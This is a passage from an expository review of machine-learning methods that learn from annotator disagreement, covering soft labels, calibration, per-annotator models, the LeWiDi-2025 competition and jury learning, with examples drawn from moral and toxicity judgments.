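The early experiments mostly concerned questions with a right answer. Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected roughly 50 judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs. Image classifiers they fine-tuned on the resulting soft labels had lower cross-entropy on new images than those they fine-tuned on hard labels. Xu and Jurgens describe two studies from 2021 that moved the idea towards language. Fornaciari and colleagues trained models to predict both the aggregated label and the soft label, to curb overconfidence on ambiguous texts. Uma and colleagues compared methods on six datasets, most of them for objective tasks, and explicitly excluded subjectivity.

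Lourie and colleagues are the exception, because they worked with moral judgments from the start. They gathered 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer scenarios in ETHICS, and kept all roughly 627,000 votes. Soft labels lowered the cross-entropy of RoBERTa, a language model of the time, from 1.043 to 1.027. The team estimated that a perfect predictor of opinion would score 0.735, so soft labels closed about a twentieth of the gap. Counting every vote separately did no better than majority labels, probably because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training.

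Lourie and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty was in understanding the stories. Language models have since become far better at reading comprehension, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that they matched people's judgments of moral dilemmas mainly where people agreed, and still failed to capture the spread of opinion on divisive ones.

In recent experiments, soft labels rarely reduced accuracy. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets and found that soft labels and separate annotations did best. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on photographs, on requests rated for politeness and on the sentence pairs that Kohli also used. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two. In the paper's detailed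 results, KL divergence fell by 32% on the photographs, 16% on the politeness requests and 13% on the sentence pairs. The average of these is about 20%, but the paper gives it as 32%.

Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to soft labels may have come from asking more people, which also corrects wrong majority labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of corrected labels from that of soft labels. They had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six people per image, and trained the same networks on the old labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On disputed images from a set designed to be ambiguous, their most capable network gained 4.4 percentage points of accuracy from the corrected majority labels and another 4.4 from the soft labels. Soft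 labels also cut its KL divergence from 0.91 to 0.48, so their larger benefit was in calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. Identifying digits is very different from judging moral questions, so these results may not carry over.

The choice of measure can reverse a result about calibration. In Kohli's experiment, the standard calibration error, which treats the majority label as the truth, was 0.036 for hard-label training and 0.098 for soft-label training, so soft labels looked worse. But under that measure, a model is underconfident if it gives 0.62 to an answer that 62% of people choose. When the error was measured against the actual share of annotators who chose each answer, soft labels reduced it from 0.090 to 0.031.

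Bisharat and colleagues ran the test closest to moral judgment. Their main data were 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators had graded each comment as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The team measured each model's error with the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and actual vote shares. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Even exact predictions of how the whole population would divide could not have scored better than about 0.069, because five votes are a small sample.

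Temperature scaling closed half of the gap between those two scores. It divides all of a finished model's raw scores by one number so that its probabilities become less extreme, and it uses only majority labels. A slightly richer adjustment, fitted to the annotators' splits, closed 67% of the gap, and training on soft labels with the same adjustment closed 70%. Temperature scaling also accounted for most of the improvement on two other datasets. Much of the benefit of soft labels on average scores therefore comes from reducing overconfidence, which developers can do more simply by adjusting a finished model's probabilities.

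Kohli tried temperature scaling and label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority's answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. Both methods adjust every item in the same way. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.49 with hard labels, at most 0.49 with either method, and 0.64 with soft labels. A developer who wants a model to be less sure about assisted dying than about theft needs data on which question people disagree about more.

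### Acting on a divided prediction

A comment filter still has to act on a prediction of 0.583. It can choose the most likely answer, draw an answer at random in proportion to its predicted support, or pass the item to a person. These options differ most in their effect on a permanent minority, a group that is repeatedly outvoted on the same kind of question. Suppose the filter faces 1,000 questions, and the same 41.7% of people disagree with the majority each time.

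If only the likeliest answer is used, even a perfectly accurate soft-label model gives the same verdicts as a plurality vote, and the minority loses all 1,000 times. In practice, soft-label training can still change some verdicts. Bisharat and colleagues compared two calibrated models, one trained on soft labels and the other on majority labels, and found that their likeliest grades differed on 19% of comments. But the models disagreed about whether the grade was "severe", which would send a comment to a moderator urgently, on only 2% of comments.

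With a lottery, the minority would win about 417 of the 1,000 questions, and a minority of 10% would win about 100. This avoids majority rule, but the verdicts go against more people, 48.6% on average (2 × 0.583 × 0.417) compared with 41.7% when the likeliest answer always wins. Chance is also a poor reason to give someone whose comment was removed while an identical one stayed up, and people could repost a comment until they won the draw, unless the deployer fixed the result for each text. A lottery would also give racist annotators a proportional share of the verdicts, whereas under plurality rule they would lose if they were few, so a lottery depends even more on a moral floor. It is easiest to defend for frequent, minor decisions, where wins and losses can even out.

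Referring items to a human reviewer helps only some minorities. If the deployer refers every item on which no answer reaches a probability of 0.7, the 41.7% minority gets a review each time. A permanent minority of 10% never does, because the model correctly gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.9. Even a review may not help the minority, since the reviewer may share the majority's view or have instructions to apply it.

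Referral also requires a model that can recognise contested items, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. In the bullying data, the model's uncertainty predicted which comments divided annotators barely better than chance (ROC AUC 0.54). Choosing comments for referral by the annotators' true disagreement did not improve the accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions when people reviewed 30% of comments. But Bisharat and colleagues measured that accuracy against the majority label, so the test could not show whether referral was fairer to dissenters. Five votes are also a rough guide to which comments are contested. Kohli found that disagreement among 100 annotators correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement among three, and at 0.74 with disagreement among ten. On the chatbot conversations, where at least 58 people had judged each item, the uncertainty of a model trained on soft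 labels tracked disagreement much better, with a correlation of 0.77.

About three quarters of the bullying comments were contested, meaning that no grade received four of the five votes, so few platforms could refer them all to a moderator. Bisharat and colleagues suggest referring the ones the model is least confident about and showing the moderator the predicted split. They have not tested this with moderators, and they warn that seeing the split could bias a moderator as easily as inform one.

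## Models of individual annotators

An annotator model has to predict which of the twelve annotators accept assisted dying, not just how many. A perfect model would answer "acceptable" for the seven who accept it and "wrong" for the other five.

Developers train the model on records that each hold a text, an annotator and a label. No annotator labels every text in a large dataset, so most pairs of text and annotator have no label, and the model has to predict the missing ones. It learns how people usually respond to a kind of text from everyone's labels, and how one annotator differs from the rest from her own. The main designs differ in how much an annotator's own labels can change the predictions for her.

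### One output layer per annotator

Later work often starts from a design that Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) tested in *Dealing with Disagreements*. All annotators share an encoder, usually a small language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The encoder turns a text *x* into a list of numbers, *e*(*x*), 768 of them in the standard version of BERT. Each annotator *j* also has an output layer, or head, with its own weights *W*(*j*) and constants *b*(*j*). The head computes a score for every possible answer:

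scores(*x*, *j*) = *W*(*j*) *e*(*x*) + *b*(*j*)

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and training lowers the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the annotator's actual labels. When Ana labels a text, training on her label adjusts her head and the shared encoder but not Ben's head. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that such models matched or beat models trained on aggregated labels at tasks such as detecting hate speech and emotions. They also found that the models' uncertainty estimates were more informative.

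Separate heads are weakest for annotators who label little. For a yes-or-no question, a head contains 1,538 numbers, made up of two weights for each of BERT's 768 outputs and two constants. One dataset of tweets, labelled as offensive or not, has 819 annotators with about 60 labels each, which is far too few to set so many numbers reliably. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) tested separate heads on these tweets. When F1 was calculated for each annotator and then averaged, the heads scored 61.9, while a model that had learned only the majority labels, and so gave everyone the same answer, scored 66.8. When F1 was calculated on all the labels pooled together, which gives prolific annotators more weight, the heads scored 74.2 and the majority model 72.0.

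### One vector per annotator

Mokhberian and colleagues replaced the heads with a list of numbers for each annotator, the vector *f*(*j*), which they add to the encoder's output. A single output layer then serves everyone:

scores(*x*, *j*) = *W*(*e*(*x*) + *f*(*j*)) + *b*

The vectors start out random and change during training. The loss has three terms:

cross-entropy + *λ* × (total length of the vectors) + *α* × (contrastive loss)

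The length penalty keeps an annotator's vector near zero unless her labels justify moving it, so the prediction for someone with few labels stays close to the shared one. For each pair of annotators who labelled the same text, the contrastive loss pulls their vectors together if they agreed and pushes them apart if they didn't. The developer sets the strength of each term with *λ* and *α*. On the offensive tweets, this model scored 69.7 per annotator and 77.4 on the pooled labels, higher than both models it was compared with, although the contrastive loss made almost no difference. On a smaller dataset about irony, its lead per annotator was within the normal variation between training runs.

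Adding the vector so late limits what it can express. If the output layer is a single linear layer, then *W*(*e*(*x*) + *f*(*j*)) equals *W e*(*x*) + *W f*(*j*), and *W f*(*j*) is the same for every text. So even if the vector contains 768 numbers, it can only make a person generally more or less likely to give each answer, regardless of the text.

The model in *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by adding the vector before the encoder processes the words. The vector's weight also depends on the sentence, so the same annotator can respond differently to different texts. A cruder method, writing the annotator's ID number into the text, lowered accuracy on the offensive tweets by about seven points, probably because the number has no meaning for a language model. The jury learning model also learns a representation of each annotator.

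### A test on moral labels

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) applied annotator models to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (Hoover et al., 2020). The corpus draws on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice, such as care with harm or loyalty with betrayal.

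The corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Twenty-three trained annotators marked which virtues and vices each tweet expressed, if any. Three to eight of them labelled each tweet, most often three or four. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low to moderate, and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity.

These labels record which moral concerns an annotator finds in a tweet, whether or not she shares them. Someone who does not value purity can still recognise an appeal to it. The task is therefore closer to applying a rule than to giving a moral opinion, and some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions. The annotators also worked in clusters, and some clusters had no tweets in common, so a difference between two annotators may partly reflect the topics they labelled.

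Ren and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each foundation, with three possible answers: virtue, vice and absent. They added an "annotator layer" to BERT and compared two versions of it. The bias-only version computes one set of scores for everyone and then adds three constants for each annotator, one per answer:

scores(*x*, *j*) = *W e*(*x*) + *b* + *B*(*j*)

Suppose the shared scores for a tweet are 1.0 for virtue, 0.2 for vice and 1.3 for absent. Adding one annotator's constants of 0.5, 0 and −0.2 gives 1.5, 0.2 and 1.1, so the model predicts "virtue" for her and "absent" for an average annotator. A penalty in the loss keeps the average of the constants across annotators near zero. This version adds only 69 numbers to the model, three for each of 23 annotators.

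The linear version first compresses BERT's output to 256 numbers, *z*(*x*), and then gives each annotator a full set of weights:

scores(*x*, *j*) = *W*(*j*) *z*(*x*) + *b*(*j*)

This is close to having one head per annotator, with 771 numbers each. It has a better chance of working here than on the offensive tweets, because these annotators gave about 5,600 labels each on average, although some gave far fewer.

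The baseline was BERT without any information about the annotators. The team scored all the models on individual labels for tweets kept out of training, using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for virtue, vice and absent. This gives the rare moral labels as much weight as "absent", which accounts for 80 to 91% of the labels.

| Foundation | Baseline | Bias-only | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
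| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 |

(The paper reports a bias-only average of 66.8, but the five scores average 66.6.) Knowing who is answering adds about ten points, so a good part of the disagreement is systematic.

To predict aggregated labels, Ren and colleagues had the model predict all 23 annotators' answers to every tweet and averaged the probabilities. The bias-only version performed about as well as BERT trained directly on aggregated labels, but the linear version did much worse. They attribute the drop to predictions about tweets unlike any that the annotator had labelled. Some of the drop may not be error, since the majority of 23 people can differ from the majority of the three or four who labelled a tweet. Still, a deployer who wants a particular person's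 judgment on a new topic would need the kind of prediction that seems to have failed here.

### Moral outlook or labelling habit

An annotator's general tendency to choose a particular label, such as "vice", is a labelling habit. A moral outlook should also affect which texts the annotator gives that label.

A model that adds the same constant to all of a person's scores can represent only a habit, such as answering "wrong" more often than other people do. In the earlier example, only Ben condemned eating meat and only Ana condemned assisted dying. To predict their answers about meat, the model must add more to Ben's score for "wrong" than to Ana's, but to predict their answers about assisted dying, it must add more to Ana's. It can't do both, however many labels Ben and Ana provide.

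Ren and colleagues tested how much their bias-only version depended on simple label frequencies. They replaced each learned constant with a ratio, the share of an annotator's labels that fall in a class divided by that class's share of all labels. An annotator who marks "vice" twice as often as the pool gets a ratio of 2 for that class. The ratios performed about as well as the learned constants. The team still concluded that the constants capture more than frequencies, because the two sets of numbers differ considerably in size. But the extra information did not noticeably improve the predictions, so it is weak evidence that the model has captured annotators' moral views.

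Label frequencies also explained much of the benefit in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. Alongside the freely learned vector, they tested one built only from an annotator's past labels. It averages one learned vector per label, so two people who use the labels in the same proportions get the same vector, even if they never agree on a text. On a dataset about emotions, accuracy averaged over six language models was 63.1% from the text alone, 67.1% with this vector and 68.5% with the freely learned one. On the offensive tweets, the figures were 75.9%, 76.8% and 75.5%, so only the vector based on label frequencies improved accuracy.

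There is some evidence that models can learn more than an annotator's habits. Ren and colleagues' linear version, which can treat Ana and Ben differently from one text to the next, scored six points higher than the bias-only version. The bias-only constants also form patterns across foundations. Two annotators who had labelled similar tweets both leaned towards "vice" for care but in opposite directions for fairness, which a general eagerness to use moral labels could not explain.

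Reddit's moral dilemmas provide a more direct test because commenters say who they think is in the wrong. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*. Their model took as input a dilemma and comments that the person giving the verdict had written elsewhere on the forum.

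| Information about the commenter | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the dilemma | 71.4% | 62.6 |

If the model were learning only how lenient a person is, random comments should help about as much as similar ones. Similar comments help more, which suggests the model also learns something about the person's views on a particular kind of conflict. But the improvement is modest. About 70% of all verdicts clear the person who posted the story, so a model that always cleared the poster would be nearly as accurate as the best one here.

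Ren and colleagues interpret the larger gains for authority, loyalty and purity as another sign of moral outlook. Psychologists call these the binding foundations and find that fewer people endorse them, whereas care and fairness have support across the political spectrum. Averaged over the virtue and vice labels, the linear version raised F1 by 19.9 points for authority and 11.4 for loyalty, compared with 10.4 for care and 6.8 for fairness. The paper reports a gain of 19.3 points for purity, but the gain calculated from its detailed scores is 24.3. The pattern depends mainly on authority and purity, since the gain for loyalty was only 1 point larger than the gain for care.

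Modeling annotators individually also helps more wherever they disagree consistently, whatever the reason. If the instructions did not make clear what counts as purity, and each annotator settled on a different reading, the gain would look the same. The corpus's creators collected data on the annotators' politics and moral values, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to it. Comparing that data with the learned weights could show whether the people who find purity in more tweets also care more about it, although 23 people is a small sample.

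### Showing a language model someone's past labels

With a large language model, a developer can instead put some of an annotator's past labels in the prompt, add a new text and have the model predict the annotator's label for it. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes such a system, built on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

The prompt starts with a description of the task and basic facts about the annotator, such as age and gender. It continues with as many of that person's labelled examples as fit, between about 16 and 35 on average depending on the dataset, and ends with the new text. The system then records the probability that the model gives each possible label. Sorensen and Choi first trained the model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, and then on examples from the dataset in question.

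This design needs no head or vector for each person, so in principle a developer could add a new annotator by collecting a few dozen labels from her, without retraining the model. The labels matter more than the demographic facts. When Sorensen and Choi cut the examples to one, the system's error in predicting sarcasm ratings rose from 0.156 to 0.185. Removing the demographic facts left the error at 0.156.

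### Results from the LeWiDi-2025 competition

Opt-ICL was the overall winner of LeWiDi-2025, the third in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report the results in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. None of its four datasets was about morality:

- Irony: 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, which 506 annotators marked as ironic or not.
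- Sarcasm: about 7,000 replies, which 872 annotators rated from 1 to 6.
- Paraphrase: 500 pairs of questions, which four annotators rated from −5 to 5 for similarity of meaning.
- Inference: the 500 sentence pairs from VariErr NLI, whose four annotators also explained their labels.

Teams could predict each annotator's answer, the soft label, or both. The organisers scored predictions of individual answers by error rate for irony and inference. For the two rating scales, they divided the distance between the predicted and actual rating by the length of the scale, so an error of 0.156 for sarcasm is about 0.8 of a point.

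They scored soft labels for irony and inference with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.23 away from the soft label for assisted dying. For the rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the predicted shares would have to move to match the actual ones. Lower scores are better on every measure.

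| Prediction | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most common | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, irony | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Individual, sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Individual, paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Individual, inference | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |
| Soft label, irony | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
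| Soft label, sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Soft label, paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Soft label, inference | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

DeMeVa also showed language models ten of each annotator's past labels, while twinhter fine-tuned a BERT-based model on pairs of texts and annotators. All three systems first predicted individuals' labels and then derived soft labels from those predictions, so modelling individuals seems to help even when only the split between annotators matters. The "most common" baseline gives every item the most frequent label, or the most frequent split, in the training data.

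The large improvements on paraphrase and inference come from unusually favourable data. Each of the four annotators had labelled hundreds of training items, and all three systems used their written explanations. The irony data are more like a typical crowdsourced moral dataset, with hundreds of annotators and no explanations. On these data, Opt-ICL predicted 28.9% of individual answers incorrectly, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

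Better language models may reduce this error. Without the additional training, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 made fewer mistakes on irony than the 12-billion version (31.2% against 33.6%). But no model can predict when people will slip and give an answer that doesn't match their settled view. In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people repeated only 74% of their offensiveness judgments. If independent slips explain this inconsistency, even a perfect model of each person's settled view would correctly predict only 85% of such answers.

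Leonardelli and colleagues also note that every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't measure how well these systems would predict the labels of someone new, such as a platform user who never labelled anything.

### People with unusual opinions

Average scores can hide large differences in how well a model predicts different people. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked for such differences in 46 English datasets, two of them about social norms. They tested 15 algorithms from six families, including separate heads, methods from recommender systems and simple averages. None was a language model shown a person's past labels.

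For every annotator they calculated a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who gave a different answer to the same text. On the assisted-dying statement alone, one of the five dissenters would score 7/11, or 0.64, and one of the seven in the majority would score 5/11, or 0.45. They also calculated sparsity, the share of texts that the annotator had not labelled. They then fitted this regression:

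error = *α* + *β*₁ × disagreement + *β*₂ × sparsity + *γ* × (number of test labels) + residual

The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range. The constant *α* differs for each combination of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset. The last term before the residual corrects for a side effect of how the team chose the test labels. The team measured all three annotator variables in standard deviations.

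The coefficient for disagreement was 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For yes-or-no answers and predictions, that means about 2.5 more mistakes per hundred for each standard deviation of disagreement. The result held when the team left out any one family of algorithms. This check matters because one of the simple averages predicts the same rating for everyone, and so is bound to do worse for dissenters.

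Sparsity had a coefficient of 0.001, which was not statistically significant. This result doesn't rule out that a person's labels help predict her other labels, because people who label a lot may differ in other ways from people who label a little, and the study did not vary the amount of data used for any given person. Sorensen and Choi varied this amount, and their system became less accurate when they gave it only one of a person's labels.

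The disagreement result is also a correlation, with at least two possible explanations. An annotator may disagree with others because she holds a rare view, which a model has had few chances to learn, or because she clicks carelessly, in which case no model could predict her well. The disagreement score does not distinguish between these cases, but having annotators label some items twice would help to separate them.

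If rare views are part of the explanation, the problem becomes serious when predictions replace people's own answers. On a yes-or-no question, every mistake about a dissenter adds a vote for the majority view. Suppose a deployer wants to know how three people who reject assisted dying would answer a question, and uses the most common of their predicted answers. If the model is right about each person 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the result matches their real view 97% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, the figure falls to 78%. Mistakes that come from a shared encoder are unlikely to be independent, so adding more dissenters to the panel may help less than expected. The three people would probably never learn that a model had predicted their answers, so they could not correct it.

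Henderson and colleagues discourage using models built on their data to replace a process that would normally ask people for their views. A deployer who uses predictions anyway can ask the real annotators a sample of the same questions and report the prediction error separately for those who disagree most often with the rest.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense when annotators are applying a fixed rule. If the aim is to record their moral opinions, such guidelines could make annotators easier to predict by removing the differences that an annotator model is supposed to preserve.

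## Jury learning: choosing whose predicted answers decide

An annotator model can predict an answer for every person in the pool, but a system that has to act still needs a single decision. If it counts all the predicted answers equally, the pool's majority decides again. In jury learning, the method of Gordon and colleagues, the deployer instead chooses whose predicted answers count. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI describes the people who labeled an ordinary classifier's training data as an implicit jury on which the majority rules.

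### From seats to a verdict

The deployer starts with a set of empty seats, twelve by default as in American courts, and specifies who may fill each one. A seat can require one characteristic, such as being conservative, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. The deployer can also assign a seat to a particular annotator. The dataset has to record these characteristics, which a developer can collect with a short survey.

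To judge a new text, the system does the following:

1. For each seat, it picks at random an annotator who fits the description.
2. It predicts how each of the twelve would label the text.
3. It combines the twelve predictions, taking the mean if the labels are ratings and a majority vote if they are categories.
4. It repeats these steps with newly drawn annotators until it has the results of 100 juries.
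5. It returns the result of the median jury as the verdict.

The annotators never see the comment, so the verdict rests on the model's predictions of their answers. Taking the median of the 100 jury results limits the damage when the model predicts a few annotators badly, because those annotators sit on only some of the juries. It does not help if the model is wrong about most annotators in the same direction. The spread of the results shows how much the verdict depended on which annotators were drawn. The system might report that 85% of the juries found a comment toxic.

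When jurors give ratings and the groups are large, the median of 100 juries is close to an average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats. A jury composition therefore works much like the survey weights of Eckman and colleagues, except that a deployer can change it after training, for any purpose, without collecting new labels.

### The model behind each juror

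Gordon and colleagues borrowed their model from recommender systems. A streaming service predicts how a viewer would rate a film from her other ratings and from those of similar viewers. Usually some people have already rated the film. Nobody has labelled a new comment, so the jury learning model also has to work from the comment's words. It combines three kinds of embedding, or learned list of numbers:

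- The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets.
- The group embeddings belong to characteristics such as "woman" or "conservative". Everyone with a characteristic shares its embedding, which helps when one person has labelled little.
- The annotator embedding belongs to one person and captures how she differs from her groups.

The model joins these lists end to end and passes them to a Deep and Cross Network, a design for large recommender systems. The network's cross layers multiply the inputs with one another. If *x*(0) is the joined list and *x*(*l*) is the list that reaches layer *l*, the layer computes

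*x*(*l* + 1) = *x*(0) ⊙ (*W*(*l*) *x*(*l*) + *b*(*l*)) + *x*(*l*)

Here *W*(*l*) and *b*(*l*) are learned weights and constants, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. These products let the same words affect different annotators' predictions differently. For example, an insult to a prophet can raise the predicted toxicity rating a lot for a religious annotator and a little for others. A model that only adds a constant for each person cannot do this, as the example of Ana and Ben showed. The deep part of the network uses ordinary layers to learn less regular combinations. The network outputs one number, the annotator's predicted rating.

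The team trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, because such models overfit quickly, and trained the other parts for eight more passes.

### Twelve seats for assisted dying

The invented pool has only four annotators who consider religion important, so it could not fill seven seats with them. Gordon and colleagues' interface refuses compositions that the dataset is too small to fill. Suppose instead that the pool is large and that the model predicts the same shares as before. In that case, 75% of religious annotators and 25% of the others would answer "wrong". If *y* of the twelve seats go to religious annotators, the expected number of votes for "wrong" is

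0.75*y* + 0.25(12 − *y*) = 3 + 0.5*y*

"Wrong" needs more than six votes, so *y* has to be at least seven. The table also shows how single juries would vote if the system drew their members at random.

| Seats for religious annotators | Expected votes for "wrong" | Juries for "acceptable" | Tied juries | Juries for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 5 | 64% | 21% | 16% |
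| 5 | 5.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| 7 | 6.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 7 | 16% | 21% | 64% |
| 12 | 9 | 1% | 4% | 95% |

A deployer who matches the jury to the annotator pool's proportions gives religious annotators four seats and gets the verdict "acceptable". Giving them seven seats changes the verdict to "wrong", although nobody's predicted answer has changed.

A seven-seat majority is fragile, because only about half of such juries vote "wrong", and in roughly four out of ten runs the median of the 100 juries would be a 6 to 6 tie. With eight seats, the median is almost always "wrong". Reporting only the verdict hides this difference, so deployers should also report the share of juries on each side.

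### Juries that change with the item

A jury's composition can depend on the text being judged, and Gordon and colleagues call such a jury conditional. In their sample program, six seats are fixed. The other six go to women if a tweet contains the hashtag #MeToo, and to Black annotators if it contains #BLM. They compare this with academic peer review, where editors pick different reviewers for each paper. They also imagine a news site whose members reserve four seats for the group an article's category concerns, such as women for articles about women's rights.

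A deployer might always fill six of a jury's twelve seats in the pool's proportions, with four non-religious annotators and two religious ones, and give the other six to religious annotators when a statement touches on religious teaching. For a statement about assisted dying, religious annotators would then hold eight seats, and the expected vote would be 7 to 5 for "wrong". If the program instead classified the same statement as "medicine" and filled all twelve seats in the pool's proportions, the expected vote would be 7 to 5 for "acceptable".

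The rule that sorts items into topics can decide a verdict, just as the allocation of jury seats can. A hashtag is also a crude guide to topic, since an attack on women that omits #MeToo would go to the default jury. Gordon and colleagues suggest using software that groups texts by topic instead. That would catch more cases, but the deployer would still have to decide which group has a special claim to judge each topic. For assisted dying, that could plausibly be religious believers, doctors, disabled people or the terminally ill.

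### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

Someone who loses under one jury may want to know how different the jury would have had to be. Gordon and colleagues answer this with a counterfactual jury, the composition closest to the current one that gives the opposite verdict. Let *p*(*k*) be the number of seats that group *k* holds now, *p\**(*k*) its number on the new jury, *s*(*k*) the group's predicted score, *n* the number of seats and *t* the threshold for a positive verdict. To turn a negative verdict into a positive one, the system solves this quadratic programme:

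minimise Σ (*p*(*k*) − *p\**(*k*))²

subject to Σ *p\**(*k*) = *n*, Σ *p\**(*k*) *s*(*k*) / *n* > *t*, and every *p\**(*k*) being a whole number of at least zero.

In the example the current jury has eight non-religious and four religious members. The scores are the predicted shares for "wrong", 0.25 and 0.75, and the threshold is one half. If *d* seats move from the non-religious to the religious group, the sum to minimise is *d*² + *d*² = 2*d*², so the best solution is the smallest *d* that reverses the verdict. The new average is

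(0.25(8 − *d*) + 0.75(4 + *d*)) / 12 = (5 + 0.5*d*) / 12

This exceeds one half only if *d* is greater than 2. Moving two seats produces an expected tie, so three must move, giving a counterfactual jury of five non-religious and seven religious members.

The programme sometimes has no solution. For example, if only 10% of non-religious and 30% of religious annotators would answer "wrong", no division of seats between these two groups produces that verdict.

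With more than two groups, the closest jury under this formula is not always the one that moves the fewest seats. Moving three seats from one group to another gives 3² + 3² = 18. Taking two seats from each of two groups and giving two to each of two others moves four seats but gives only 4 × 2² = 16. A deployer who tells users that a verdict was "three seats away" should therefore count the seats directly. Because seats must be whole numbers, finding the closest jury is an integer programme, which is harder in general than the convex optimisation problem Gordon and colleagues describe. With twelve seats and a handful of groups, a computer can try every composition.

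### How well the model predicts jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 107,620 social media comments that an earlier team had collected. Five annotators had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators gave an average of about 31 ratings each. They also reported their race, gender, age, education and politics, and whether religion was important to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

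The team compared their model with a standard classifier, also built on BERTweet, that makes one prediction per comment. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, measured in points on the scale.

| Whose ratings the model predicts | Standard classifier | Jury learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Single annotators | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
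| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Average of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators than for Asian ones, and jury learning nearly closed that gap. Even when average error is equal across racial groups, it may be higher for people with unusual opinions within a group, whom Lowmanstone and colleagues found harder to predict.

When the team removed the annotator embeddings and kept the group information, the error for single annotators was 0.81. Knowing someone's groups lowered the error by 0.09, and knowing the individual lowered it by a further 0.20. Most of the improvement came from personal differences that race, gender and politics do not explain. Deployers will usually allot seats by these same characteristics, which makes seats an imprecise way to select opinions. In the invented example, for instance, a quarter of the religious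 jurors accept assisted dying.

The test on groups of ten used 550 comments, each rated by ten people. If the model's errors about the ten people were independent, averaging would reduce the error from 0.61 to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The actual figure of 0.27 suggests that the model tends to misjudge a comment in the same direction for several people, and drawing more jurors cannot correct that shared error.

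These ten-person juries also consisted of whoever had rated the comment. The results show that the model can predict a group's average, but no deployer had chosen the groups. A direct test would recruit people who match the jury seats a deployer specified, have them rate new comments, and compare their average with the predicted verdict.

### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues surveyed 18 moderators of online communities to find out what juries people would choose, paying them $40 each. Seventeen moderated on Discord, a chat platform. The survey described a hypothetical social media company, YourPlatform, and showed each moderator a sample of comments. The moderators then filled twelve jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The team excluded two juries from the analysis because the moderators who chose them had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone",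 which left 16.

The annotators behind the training data were 74% White. Non-White people held about three quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share among the annotators. The share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high on the juries, a large multiple because they made up at most about 3% of the annotators. The balance between liberals and conservatives did not change significantly.

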